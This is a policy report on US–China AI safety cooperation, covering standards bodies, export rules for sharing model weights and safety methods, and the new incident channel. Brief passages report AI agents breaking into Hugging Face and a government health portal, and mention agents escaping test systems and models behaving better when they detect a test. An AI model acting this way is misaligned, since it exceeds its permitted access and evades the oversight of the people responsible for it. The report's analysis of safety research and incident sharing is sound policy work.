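Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, US agencies are to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, 2026). CAISI, which the Commerce Department renamed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, also helps develop voluntary standards.

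In the 2024 rule, BIS described the government's role in standards as mainly consultative, with companies and universities doing most of the work. Legal caution is therefore a concern, because if a company's lawyers keep its engineers out of standards meetings, the government usually has no team of officials ready to replace them.

### Would the standards favor rivals?

Klotz explains that a company writing a standard wants the text to match its own products, so that its competitors have to pay for changes instead. The company may also own patents that everyone who follows the standard must license. The people who write the first drafts often have the most influence, and Chinese companies sometimes have government money to help them write drafts.

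Some attempts to use this influence break the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. But such cases seem to be rare. When NIST asked about Chinese influence in 2021, only one of 15 submissions from American private-sector organizations described an instance of undue influence, and two others said the concern existed. These submissions also come from interested parties, some of whom may have kept quiet because they feared losing business in China.

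According to Barrett, a later study for NIST similarly found that China's growing participation in ISO and the IEC had brought little increase in its effective influence, but that its influence was stronger in the ITU.

Two safeguards limit one country's influence over standards. Most international standards bodies work by consensus, so a proposal needs support from people with different interests. Most standards are also voluntary, so companies can ignore a bad one. Safeguards are weaker in the ITU, but its study groups still rejected "New IP" in 2020. Huawei and its partners had proposed this redesign of the internet, which critics said would give governments more control over users. The House Select Committee says that parts of the proposal have since reappeared under other names.

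Klotz notes that governments often make ITU standards compulsory by writing them into national law. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones that could shut out foreign companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China could get the ITU to adopt its own standard and then require it at home as an "international" one.

Phones must follow the same 5G standards to connect to a network, but two laboratories can test an AI model for deception in different ways. Companies therefore face less pressure to accept a rival's safety test than a rival's 5G standard, and they probably have fewer patents at stake.

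The market is a weaker safeguard for safety tests, though. A phone maker has good reason to ignore a standard that causes dropped calls, but an AI company might prefer a weak safety test because it is cheaper to pass. If the experts who would have objected stay away, the weak test may be adopted. This danger doesn't depend on China, since American companies could also push for a weak test.

There are good reasons to want some separate standards. Scientists still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive, and Barrett cites research showing that a standard adopted too early can hold back innovation. Two independent tests might catch faults that a single shared test would miss, and a developer would find it harder to train a model to pass both. Countries may also disagree about what counts as safe. CAISI treats agreement with Communist Party talking points as a fault in a model,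 and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a standard that does the same.

Separate tests cause fewer problems if laboratories can compare the results. The nonprofit and Zhipu could agree on how to describe a test, how many times to run it and how to report errors, while each country kept its own threshold for a safe score. The standards exclusion is useful for such work.

### Is losing influence worse than sharing technology?

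BIS did not estimate either harm, so its claim that one "far outweighs" the other is a judgment. That judgment rests partly on the claim that the exclusion releases only "low-level" technology. This may be fair for many standards, but the exclusion can also cover a private set of hacking tasks, which could be valuable to a competitor.

Listed companies could also attend meetings mainly to learn what their competitors know. The House Select Committee's letter cites a 2018 civil complaint about a closed telecommunications summit that Facebook had barred Huawei from attending. The complaint alleges that Futurewei told employees to register under fake American company names and sent reports on the meeting to China. The summit was not a standards committee, but the allegations, if true, show why companies worry about what they say in front of competitors. They also show that barring a company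 from a meeting may not keep it from learning what happened there.

A company in a standards meeting can protect itself to some extent because it decides what to disclose. It has a commercial reason to keep its best methods secret whether or not the EAR requires a license. A safety nonprofit may want its methods to spread, which gives it less reason to be careful. It therefore needs its own rules about what to disclose in meetings.

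Keeping listed companies out also has drawbacks. They may set up their own meetings, as Chinese organizations considered doing after the NeurIPS dispute, and Americans would then learn less about their work. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European standards experts think excluding China altogether would probably destroy the international standards system.

On balance, BIS's case for the exclusion is reasonable, even though it overstated the evidence. Companies really were cautious, the permission covers a limited range of items, and participants can still refuse to share anything sensitive. But the case doesn't extend easily to private safety work. Preventing the nonprofit from sending Zhipu a private report on a dangerous flaw doesn't take a committee seat from an American or give one to a rival body. An exemption for that report would need a different justification, such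 as the harm that fixing the flaw would prevent.

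## Meeting Chinese and European export rules

Even with an American exemption for safety work, Zhipu would have to follow Chinese law on what it sends in return. China has its own list of technologies that need permission to be exported, and in October 2026 it proposed adding powerful AI models to it. If the nonprofit brings in a British university to run some of the tests, British law applies to whatever the university sends abroad. Permission from one government doesn't satisfy the others, so the partners have to check every transfer under the sender's law, and sometimes under American law as well.

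### China's Announcement 48

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a proposed revision of their Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The commerce ministry explained the proposal in answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

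Comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on December 1, still describes the final scope as undecided.

Earlier revisions took much longer than a few weeks. The ministry opened comments on one in December 2022 and finished it a year later, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), a notice from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body. The next took from January to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). If the AI list took as long as these revisions did, it would become final between late April and early October 2027, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The 2023 list took effect the day it was published, so the partners may get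 no warning.

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since October 16, Chinese exporters have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list, even if the export had already begun. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives four triggers:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
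- a change that puts the technology under a foreign owner or controller
- anything else the commerce ministry specifies

Registration is a filing, not an approval, and exporters have to judge for themselves whether the list covers their technology, according to National Law Review (2026). ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, so if Zhipu lends weights to a safety tester for free and without a contract, that may still count as an export.

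By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released or licensed models abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. So registration can take less than a week, at least for well-known companies whose success the government wants to publicize.

### Which models the draft covers

Two of the proposed license requirements matter most for model developers. One applies to the "core technology" of a large model that meets any of three tests:

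- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in a model.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and methods for improving training. The other requirement applies to models of any size trained on "important data". In Chinese law, important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Training on "core data", a more sensitive category, would lead to a ban.

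Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that one exception to the important-data requirement covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. Because Zhipu doesn't disclose much about its training data, the nonprofit would have to take the company's word on whether an exception applies.

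ChinaTalk reports that, as of October 20, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations. The largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. None of Zhipu's models did, though its next release might.

The top-ten test is the least predictable, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body. It refers to "mainstream" evaluators in China and abroad and to measures such as overall performance, worldwide use and *anquan* performance, which can mean safety or security. A fairly small Zhipu model could therefore need a license because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, and a public ranking based on results like that might be enough to meet the test. If officials regarded the nonprofit as a mainstream evaluator,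 its own ranking could mean that the model it wanted to borrow needed a license.

### What the draft leaves out or makes easier

The draft does not cover AI technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. This exclusion should apply to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But National Law Review points out that a first release is not "already public", so a developer would have to check the rules before releasing a new model that met one of the tests.

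The proposed model controls also exclude use of a model through a website, an app or an API. China has therefore taken roughly the position BIS held before its June order against Anthropic, that using a model is different from receiving it. The ministry also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device but did not define "lightweight".

Running a restricted model on servers abroad would need a license, even if the Chinese developer kept control of it. The license might be automatic if the developer used its own overseas cloud. The ministry also proposes automatic licensing for several other activities, including open-source releases, joint research "using overseas resources" and work on international standards. It says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the exporter files the paperwork.

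The provision on joint research could be the most valuable of these for a safety project, and the EAR has nothing like it for a listed partner. However, the ministry hasn't published the procedure or explained what counts as overseas resources. A year of shared experiments on British computers seems to qualify, but sending a model to Britain for a one-week test might not.

None of this easing applies to the banned technologies. An ordinary license for a restricted technology also takes two steps. The exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before substantive negotiations or signing, and then the license itself, so Zhipu would have to approach officials while its plans with the nonprofit were still rough.

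The ministry has promised more help with technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body in Shanghai. That could make it easier for Zhipu to work with a safety laboratory in Brazil, a founding member, than with one in California.

刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 企业出海（三）* that China has a separate licensing system for dual-use items. Zhipu would need to check those rules too, because a technology missing from the catalogue could still need a license under that system.

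### What this means for safety work

Suppose Zhipu wants the British university to test its next model before release, and the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Sending the weights would require registration now and a license once the list is final, unless the ministries change the draft. Zhipu could avoid both by keeping the model in China and letting the university query it through an API. The university could then find out which dangerous questions the model answers, but it couldn't run tests that need the weights.

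**Joint red-teaming**, in which both teams attack a model to find its weaknesses, can also mostly take place through an API, but sharing the tools is harder. The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a license for some AI technology that finds software flaws. Zhipu could let the university watch how its model behaves in a hacking test, but it might not be able to hand over the system that runs the attacks.

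Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since 2021, also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws in a product with foreign organizations other than the product's supplier. If the red team found a new flaw in a web browser, Zhipu could tell the browser's maker but probably not the nonprofit. It is less clear whether a jailbreak of Zhipu's own model counts as such a flaw.

Transcripts and training records can also fall under China's data-transfer and secrecy rules. Sending important data abroad requires a security assessment by China's internet regulator, and state secrets may not leave without official approval. The registration form also has a question about the technology's secrecy grade. The partners should therefore use made-up documents in their tests, not real files from a Chinese hospital or power company.

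An unpublished safety method is harder to classify. If Zhipu found a way to train its 2.4-trillion-parameter model to be more honest, officials could treat the method as technology for improving training, which the draft covers. A general account of why the method works seems less likely to be covered. Publishing the method would solve the problem for later exchanges, but the first publication might need clearance. The ministry's list of activities with eased controls includes open-source releases but doesn't mention first publication in a paper, so Zhipu might do better to release the method as open-source code.

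American export law excludes drafts meant for publication, so the nonprofit could be free to send its half of a joint manuscript while Zhipu was still waiting for a license to send its half.

The two governments may eventually be able to pass on urgent warnings themselves. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system would not permit Zhipu or the nonprofit to exchange anything.

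### The European and British research exclusions

The European Union controls exports under its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Britain has its own legislation but kept very similar definitions after leaving the EU. The EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland, so a university in Belfast has to follow it.

Both systems exclude technology "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. This exclusion is close to the American definition of published material and should cover the same open-source test code and open weights.

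The European exclusion for research is narrower than the American one. It covers "basic scientific research", meaning experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The purpose of the work therefore matters more than the plan to publish, which is central to the American exclusion.

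A study of how language models represent true and false statements would probably count as basic research. A project to stop Zhipu's next model from deceiving its users has a practical aim, so it probably wouldn't, even if the researchers planned to publish everything.

In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before submitting a paper on how bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier got the license but argued that the work was exempt as basic research. A court disagreed in 2013 because the research had a practical aim. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the exemption applied.

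The narrow exclusion causes less trouble for AI safety than for virology, because a researcher needs it only if the rules cover the technology. Dangerous viruses are on the European control list. AI safety methods generally aren't, and neither the EU nor Britain combines a catch-all class like EAR99 with a list of companies like the Entity List. A British university can usually email Zhipu an unpublished training method without a license, whether or not the research is basic.

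Both systems can still require a license for unlisted technology connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and Britain has applied its military-use control to China since 2022. The university should take BIS's allegation about Zhipu and the Chinese military seriously when it checks for such uses, even though the American listing has no direct force in British law.

Hacking research needs a separate check because both control lists include some technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defenses. Both lists exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. The American control list has a similar exemption, but it is less useful for work with Zhipu because the Entity List can still require a license.

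### How the rules compare

| | United States | EU and Britain | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Items on the control list for some destinations; for Zhipu, everything subject to the EAR | Items on the control list, plus some military and weapons uses | Restricted technologies on the catalogue |
| Public material | Excluded, with a few exceptions | Excluded | Excluded if already public |
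| Unpublished research | Excluded if the researchers are free to publish and intend to | Excluded if basic | No general exclusion; automatic license proposed for some joint research |
| Draft sent to a foreign co-author | Excluded if the authors intend to publish it | No separate exclusion | No separate exclusion |
| Showing technology to a foreign colleague at home | Can be a deemed export | Generally not an export | Not one of the named registration triggers |
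| Standards work | Excluded for low-level technology | No separate exclusion | Automatic license proposed |

The American exclusions are broader than the European ones, but American researchers need them more often, because the EAR covers so much when the recipient is Zhipu. A British researcher with an unpublished chatbot test would rarely need an exclusion.

### American items stay American abroad

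The EAR still applies to an American item after it reaches another country. If the nonprofit emails a private EAR99 script to the British university, it ordinarily needs no license. If the university then forwards the script to Zhipu, that re-export requires a license from BIS, even though British law may require nothing. The university could face American penalties, as Bosch did for its sales to Huawei.

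Software that the university writes itself, without American code or technology, is generally outside the EAR. If its programmers copy parts of the nonprofit's script into their own, the EAR may apply, because American rules can cover a foreign-made item that contains controlled American material. The threshold depends on the material and the destination. Keeping the two programs in separate folders, with a record of who wrote each, is easier than working out later whether the rules apply.

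The EAR can also cover some foreign-made products that contain no American parts but depend on American technology. ABC News reported that this rule applied to the companies BIS listed in March 2025, including the Beijing Academy. The details vary by entry, so a British partner should read the academy's entry rather than assume it matches Zhipu's.

Published material and the results of fundamental research are still not subject to the EAR abroad, so the university can share them with Zhipu without BIS authorization.

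### Adding a British university to the project

In this example, the nonprofit, Zhipu and the British university want to test whether Zhipu's unreleased 2.4-trillion-parameter model deceives its users. The table applies if the private scripts are EAR99 and not on the British control list, and if nobody knows of a prohibited use.

| Transfer | American rules | British rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
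| Zhipu offers both partners access through an API | Check what the nonprofit puts in its prompts | Check what the university puts in its prompts | Outside the proposed model controls |
| Zhipu sends the weights to the university | Ordinarily not covered | No export from Britain | Registration now; a license once the list is final, possibly automatic |
| The nonprofit sends the university a private script | No license | No export from Britain | Not covered |
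| The university forwards that script to Zhipu | License needed | Usually no license | Not covered |
| The university sends Zhipu its own private script | Generally not covered | Usually no license | Not covered |
| The partners publish the paper and code | Outside the EAR | Usually no license | Zhipu checks its own contribution first |

The simplest plan is for Zhipu to keep the model in China and provide an API. The nonprofit and the university can share private scripts with each other, run them on their own computers and send Zhipu's model only the questions. If they don't want Zhipu to train on those questions, they need a contract that forbids it, because the export rules won't protect them.

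If the study requires the weights, Zhipu should name both partners when it registers the export. A registration or license that names only the university might not cover a copy sent on to the nonprofit in California.

The British partner makes the most difference when the project sends improvements back to Zhipu. Suppose the project retrains the model to be more honest. If the nonprofit did the retraining in California, it would probably need an American license to return the new weights privately. If the university did the work in Britain with its own methods, it could probably return them without an American license. But the nonprofit would still need a license to give the university a private training recipe if it knew the recipe would reach Zhipu.

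The partners should agree on this division of work before anyone shares a file, and their contract should make each transfer conditional on the sender getting any permission it needs. They could start with the API tests while Zhipu registers the weights. If BIS refuses a license for the nonprofit's private script, the university can write its own, provided it works from published descriptions and not from the nonprofit's code.

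## Deciding which safety knowledge to share

Export law is a poor guide to what the nonprofit should share with Zhipu. The standards exclusion can let it send a private set of hacking tasks, while the Entity List can bar it from sending an unpublished method for making a model more honest. The nonprofit therefore has to judge for itself what would help and what would do harm.

### The case for helping a rival

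The argument for sharing a piece of safety knowledge depends on four claims, and it fails if any of them is false for that piece.

**Accidents and misuse cross borders.** In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Criminals anywhere can also download open models from Chinese companies such as Zhipu, so weak safeguards there are a problem for Americans too.

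A country can protect itself from some harms without helping its rival, for example by fixing its own software. If a Chinese chatbot gives bad medical advice in China, Americans are mostly unaffected. But defenses at home are less reliable against an engineered virus or a cyberattack that spreads by itself.

The United States has shared safety knowledge with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Those early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, but many AI methods are too complex to explain without revealing sensitive information.

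Sharing safety knowledge may not make a rival's systems safer. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. A developer might train its model on a shared test until the model passes, then release it with more confidence even though it is no safer. This is a good reason to doubt supposed fixes, but a weaker objection to sharing warnings, because a developer that learns of a fault can delay a release even if it can't fix the fault.

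**The knowledge adds little to the rival's power.** This claim has to be checked for each method. The usual counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. It makes models better behaved and also much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that advances AI everywhere and knowledge that helps a rival catch up. Sharing a method that every leading laboratory already uses does neither.

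Sharing safety knowledge helps only if the rival will use it. Methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests are widely published, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in Irregular's tests. Zhipu may have decided that refusals weren't worth adding, in which case more advice won't help. Chinese officials have also been dismissive at times. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Foreign Ministry called American technology leaders' appeals to slow AI development "fear-mongering".

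But Beijing seems to take some of the risks seriously. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and President Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". The fourth claim is probably strongest for knowledge about controlling agents, because a company's customers are unhappy when its agents ignore instructions. It is weaker for safeguards against hacking, because the victims are usually not the company's own customers.

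### A model that is 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

Whether he is right depends on what the percentages apply to. Let *A* be the harm that Americans can expect from accidents and criminal misuse of Zhipu's models. Let *C* be the harm they can expect if the Chinese state uses those models against them. Suppose the technique cuts *A* by 25 percent and raises *C* by 2 percent. Sharing it reduces the total harm if

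0.25 × *A* > 0.02 × *C*

So the United States should share the technique unless *C* is more than 12.5 times as large as *A*. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic may think *A* is larger, while someone who expects a war over Taiwan may think *C* is a hundred times larger. These two people could disagree about sharing even if they agreed on every test result.

The answer also depends on whether Zhipu can gain the extra capability without adopting the safety part. If it can, and the chance that it adopts the safety part is one in five, the expected safety benefit falls to 5 percent of *A* and the limit drops from 12.5 to 2.5. If the two effects can't be separated, a low chance of adoption reduces both equally and the limit stays at 12.5.

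People may also use a safer model more. Suppose accidents increase in proportion to both a model's capability and its use. If use stayed the same, the technique would reduce *A* to 0.75 × 1.02, or about 77 percent of its old level. A 31 percent increase in use would cancel the improvement.

It is hard to measure how much safer a technique makes a model. Suppose a jailbreak used to work in 40 percent of attempts and now works in 30 percent. The success rate per attempt has fallen by 25 percent, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries falls only from 99.4 to 97.2 percent. The technique therefore reduces the risk by 25 percent for a casual user who tries once, but by only about 2 percent for a persistent criminal who tries ten times.

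"2 percent more capable" has a different problem, which is that its meaning depends on where the scale's zero is set. On the CAISI scale described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, so 2 percent would be 16 points, which would raise its chance of solving a task from 50 to about 52 percent. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model and task without changing any prediction, and 2 percent would then be 36 points. A small gain might also make no difference to most tasks but get a model past the last obstacle in a cyberattack.

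The nonprofit can still test the technique by applying it to an open model and running the same jailbreak and capability tests before and after. This would measure the technique's effects, but only on those tests and that model. Nobody can measure a 25 percent reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, so Sheehan's example is best read as advice to look for a large safety benefit and a very small gain in capability. If the two look similar, the decision will depend on effects that nobody can measure.

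### Grading the knowledge

For any joint work, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether it could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw.

They apply these questions to four areas and judge cooperation to be easier on verification research (ways to check claims about AI systems) and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the last two. They compare risks but don't try to measure benefits. The grades below add a judgment about benefits and use narrower categories.

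| Knowledge | Example | Benefit | Danger | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | How an agent got out of a test system, and the signs in its logs | High | Low once the hole is closed | Share quickly |
| Evaluation methods | How to check whether a model behaves better when it detects a test | High | Low | Publish |
| Tests for biological or cyber capabilities | 200 questions on growing a dangerous virus, with expert answers | High | High | Share the general design, not the questions or answers |
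| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | A way to detect that a model doesn't believe its own answer | Uncertain, perhaps high | Medium | Publish basic findings, but check tools first |
| Training for obedience | A method that keeps an agent to its orders through a ten-hour job | Medium | High | Usually withhold |
| Safeguards against theft | A rule that no one employee can copy a model's weights | Medium | Low for general rules, high for a company's own setup | Share only the general rules |
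| Hardware for verifying agreements | A device that reports how much computing a data center used for training | High if there is an agreement to verify | Medium | Develop it in public |

Incident reports are the best safety knowledge to share first. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. A useful report would explain what the agent did, how the developer noticed it and what stopped it. It can leave out the exact software flaw until the supplier has fixed it.

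The two rows on testing differ because of what the tests contain. Telling Zhipu to run each question 20 times reveals nothing dangerous. A list of questions about a virus shows which steps experts find difficult, and the answers explain how to get past them. Sheehan considers tests for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could discuss, but warns that testing for an ability can be close to building it. If the details are too risky, the discussion can be limited to general approaches. For example, the nonprofit could describe how it compares beginners who use a model with beginners who use a search engine, without naming the laboratory task.

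**Interpretability** research is hard to grade because the same discovery can have opposite uses. A researcher who finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals might strengthen it or switch it off. This matters more for open models, because anyone with the weights can make the change.

Obedience training is often called a safety method, but its effect on safety depends on whom the model obeys. An agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email is safer for almost everyone. But an army would also want an agent that reliably carries out any order from its owner, and BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List over alleged military work. A method for making a model admit uncertainty should be graded as safer to share than a method for making it follow orders, even if a company uses both in the same training run.

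Safeguards against the theft of model weights would help Zhipu less than they would help a developer of closed models. Zhipu publishes the weights of its main models, so the safeguards would protect only models it hasn't released. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing common technical frameworks for protecting weights while each company keeps its actual defenses confidential. Countries have already cooperated in this way on cryptography standards.

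**Verification hardware** could let countries check each other's compliance with a limit on AI training without seeing each other's models. The Open Skies treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. If countries develop the hardware jointly, a partner could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying people to find flaws would reduce that danger. Engineers might also have to reveal how their chips work, although some proposed devices don't depend on the chip's design.

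Lending computing power to Zhipu falls under Bucknall and colleagues' infrastructure category, which is riskier because the same chips can also train harmful systems. General testing software such as Britain's Inspect is less worrying because it probably reveals nothing sensitive about national infrastructure.

### What refusing costs, and what sharing costs

Chinese researchers have been the largest group of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, when they overtook the British, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But most American safety research has no foreign co-author, so ending these collaborations would affect a minority of papers. A count of papers doesn't measure what people learn from each other in conversation, though.

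Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing shows how hard it is for the United States to benefit from research in China without also helping Chinese AI companies. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced "residual nets", a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

The effect of export rules on talent is harder to assess, since there appears to be no reliable estimate of how many safety researchers have left the United States, or decided not to come, because of them. The June order against Anthropic showed that a government can suddenly bar foreign staff from the models they work on, and the NeurIPS dispute made some Chinese researchers afraid to submit papers. Both events could persuade good people to work elsewhere.

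Refusing contact also means knowing less about the other side. Sheehan doesn't think the two governments can trust each other, but he argues that talks can show whether Chinese officials have thought seriously about a risk. Without information, each side will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety. Americans could also miss useful discoveries, since the next advance in testing might come from a Chinese laboratory.

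A joint project can give a dishonest partner access to systems it could copy or sabotage. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models, though The Business Times reports that Beijing calls the accusations groundless. A shared method could also shorten the American lead. CAISI's comparison put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about six months behind, so a method that saved the company one month of work would remove about a sixth of that lead. An incident report is unlikely to save that much time, but a good method for training agents might.

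The nonprofit can also correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken disclosure. It can still send withheld material next year, unless an accident happens first, but it can't take back a training method it has already shared. This is a good reason to withhold the high-danger material when in doubt, but a poor reason to withhold everything else.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

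The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss some of the same safety knowledge. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

The idea had been revived in the spring. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks. According to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system on September 20 for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

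The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese version is almost identical, except that it uses "AI" instead of the American "SI". The Chinese version also schedules the next round "in November" rather than "by November".

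In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is a sensible start because evaluation methods are among the safest items in the table above.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, favored firm rules for reporting incidents. It said the November round of US-China AI talks could define a "major risk" and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had recommended a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but a government could withhold the incidents that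 embarrass it most.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. Without those reports, a hotline would be of little use because the officials answering it could know less about an incident than the press.

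Earlier hotlines have often failed for political reasons. Karson and Koh note that calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after military aircraft collided in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice. They recommend putting the AI channel in civilian agencies and using it for routine exchanges, so the people at each end know each other before an emergency.

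There has been little visible progress since September. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this agreement.

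The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on November 27. As of early December, neither government appears to have said publicly whether it took place. In a November 24 opinion article for Caixin, Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

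The channel is for governments, so the nonprofit can't use it to warn Zhipu. The nonprofit could give CAISI a report and ask officials to pass on a warning, but they would decide whether to do so.

### Should the United States trade chips for safety promises?

China wants fewer restrictions on chips, and the United States wants safer Chinese models. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. The news site Domino Theory reports that he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they failed to stop China from building powerful AI.

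Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the same think tank, wants tighter controls alongside narrow safety talks. He thinks China sees the talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He also thinks a larger lead would give the United States time to write good safety rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also supports tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and governments will hesitate to regulate. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. A national lead also wouldn't stop American companies from rushing to beat each other.

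Triolo replies that tighter controls, and language that portrays Chinese progress as theft, will make safety talks harder. The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, partly support this. American participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks drifted toward politics because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

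In these accounts, Chinese officials object to the controls but do not publicly propose a specific trade. In Geneva they strongly opposed restrictions on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said China "firmly opposes" a series of recent American trade restrictions (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) argue instead that more controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If they are right, Beijing has less reason to make concessions in exchange for looser controls.

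Sheehan would keep chips out of the safety talks, as would MacCarthy and Schonander. Sheehan argues that a country won't do safety work well if it sees the work as a concession to someone else. The US government has so far taken the same position on chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda for the AI mechanism.

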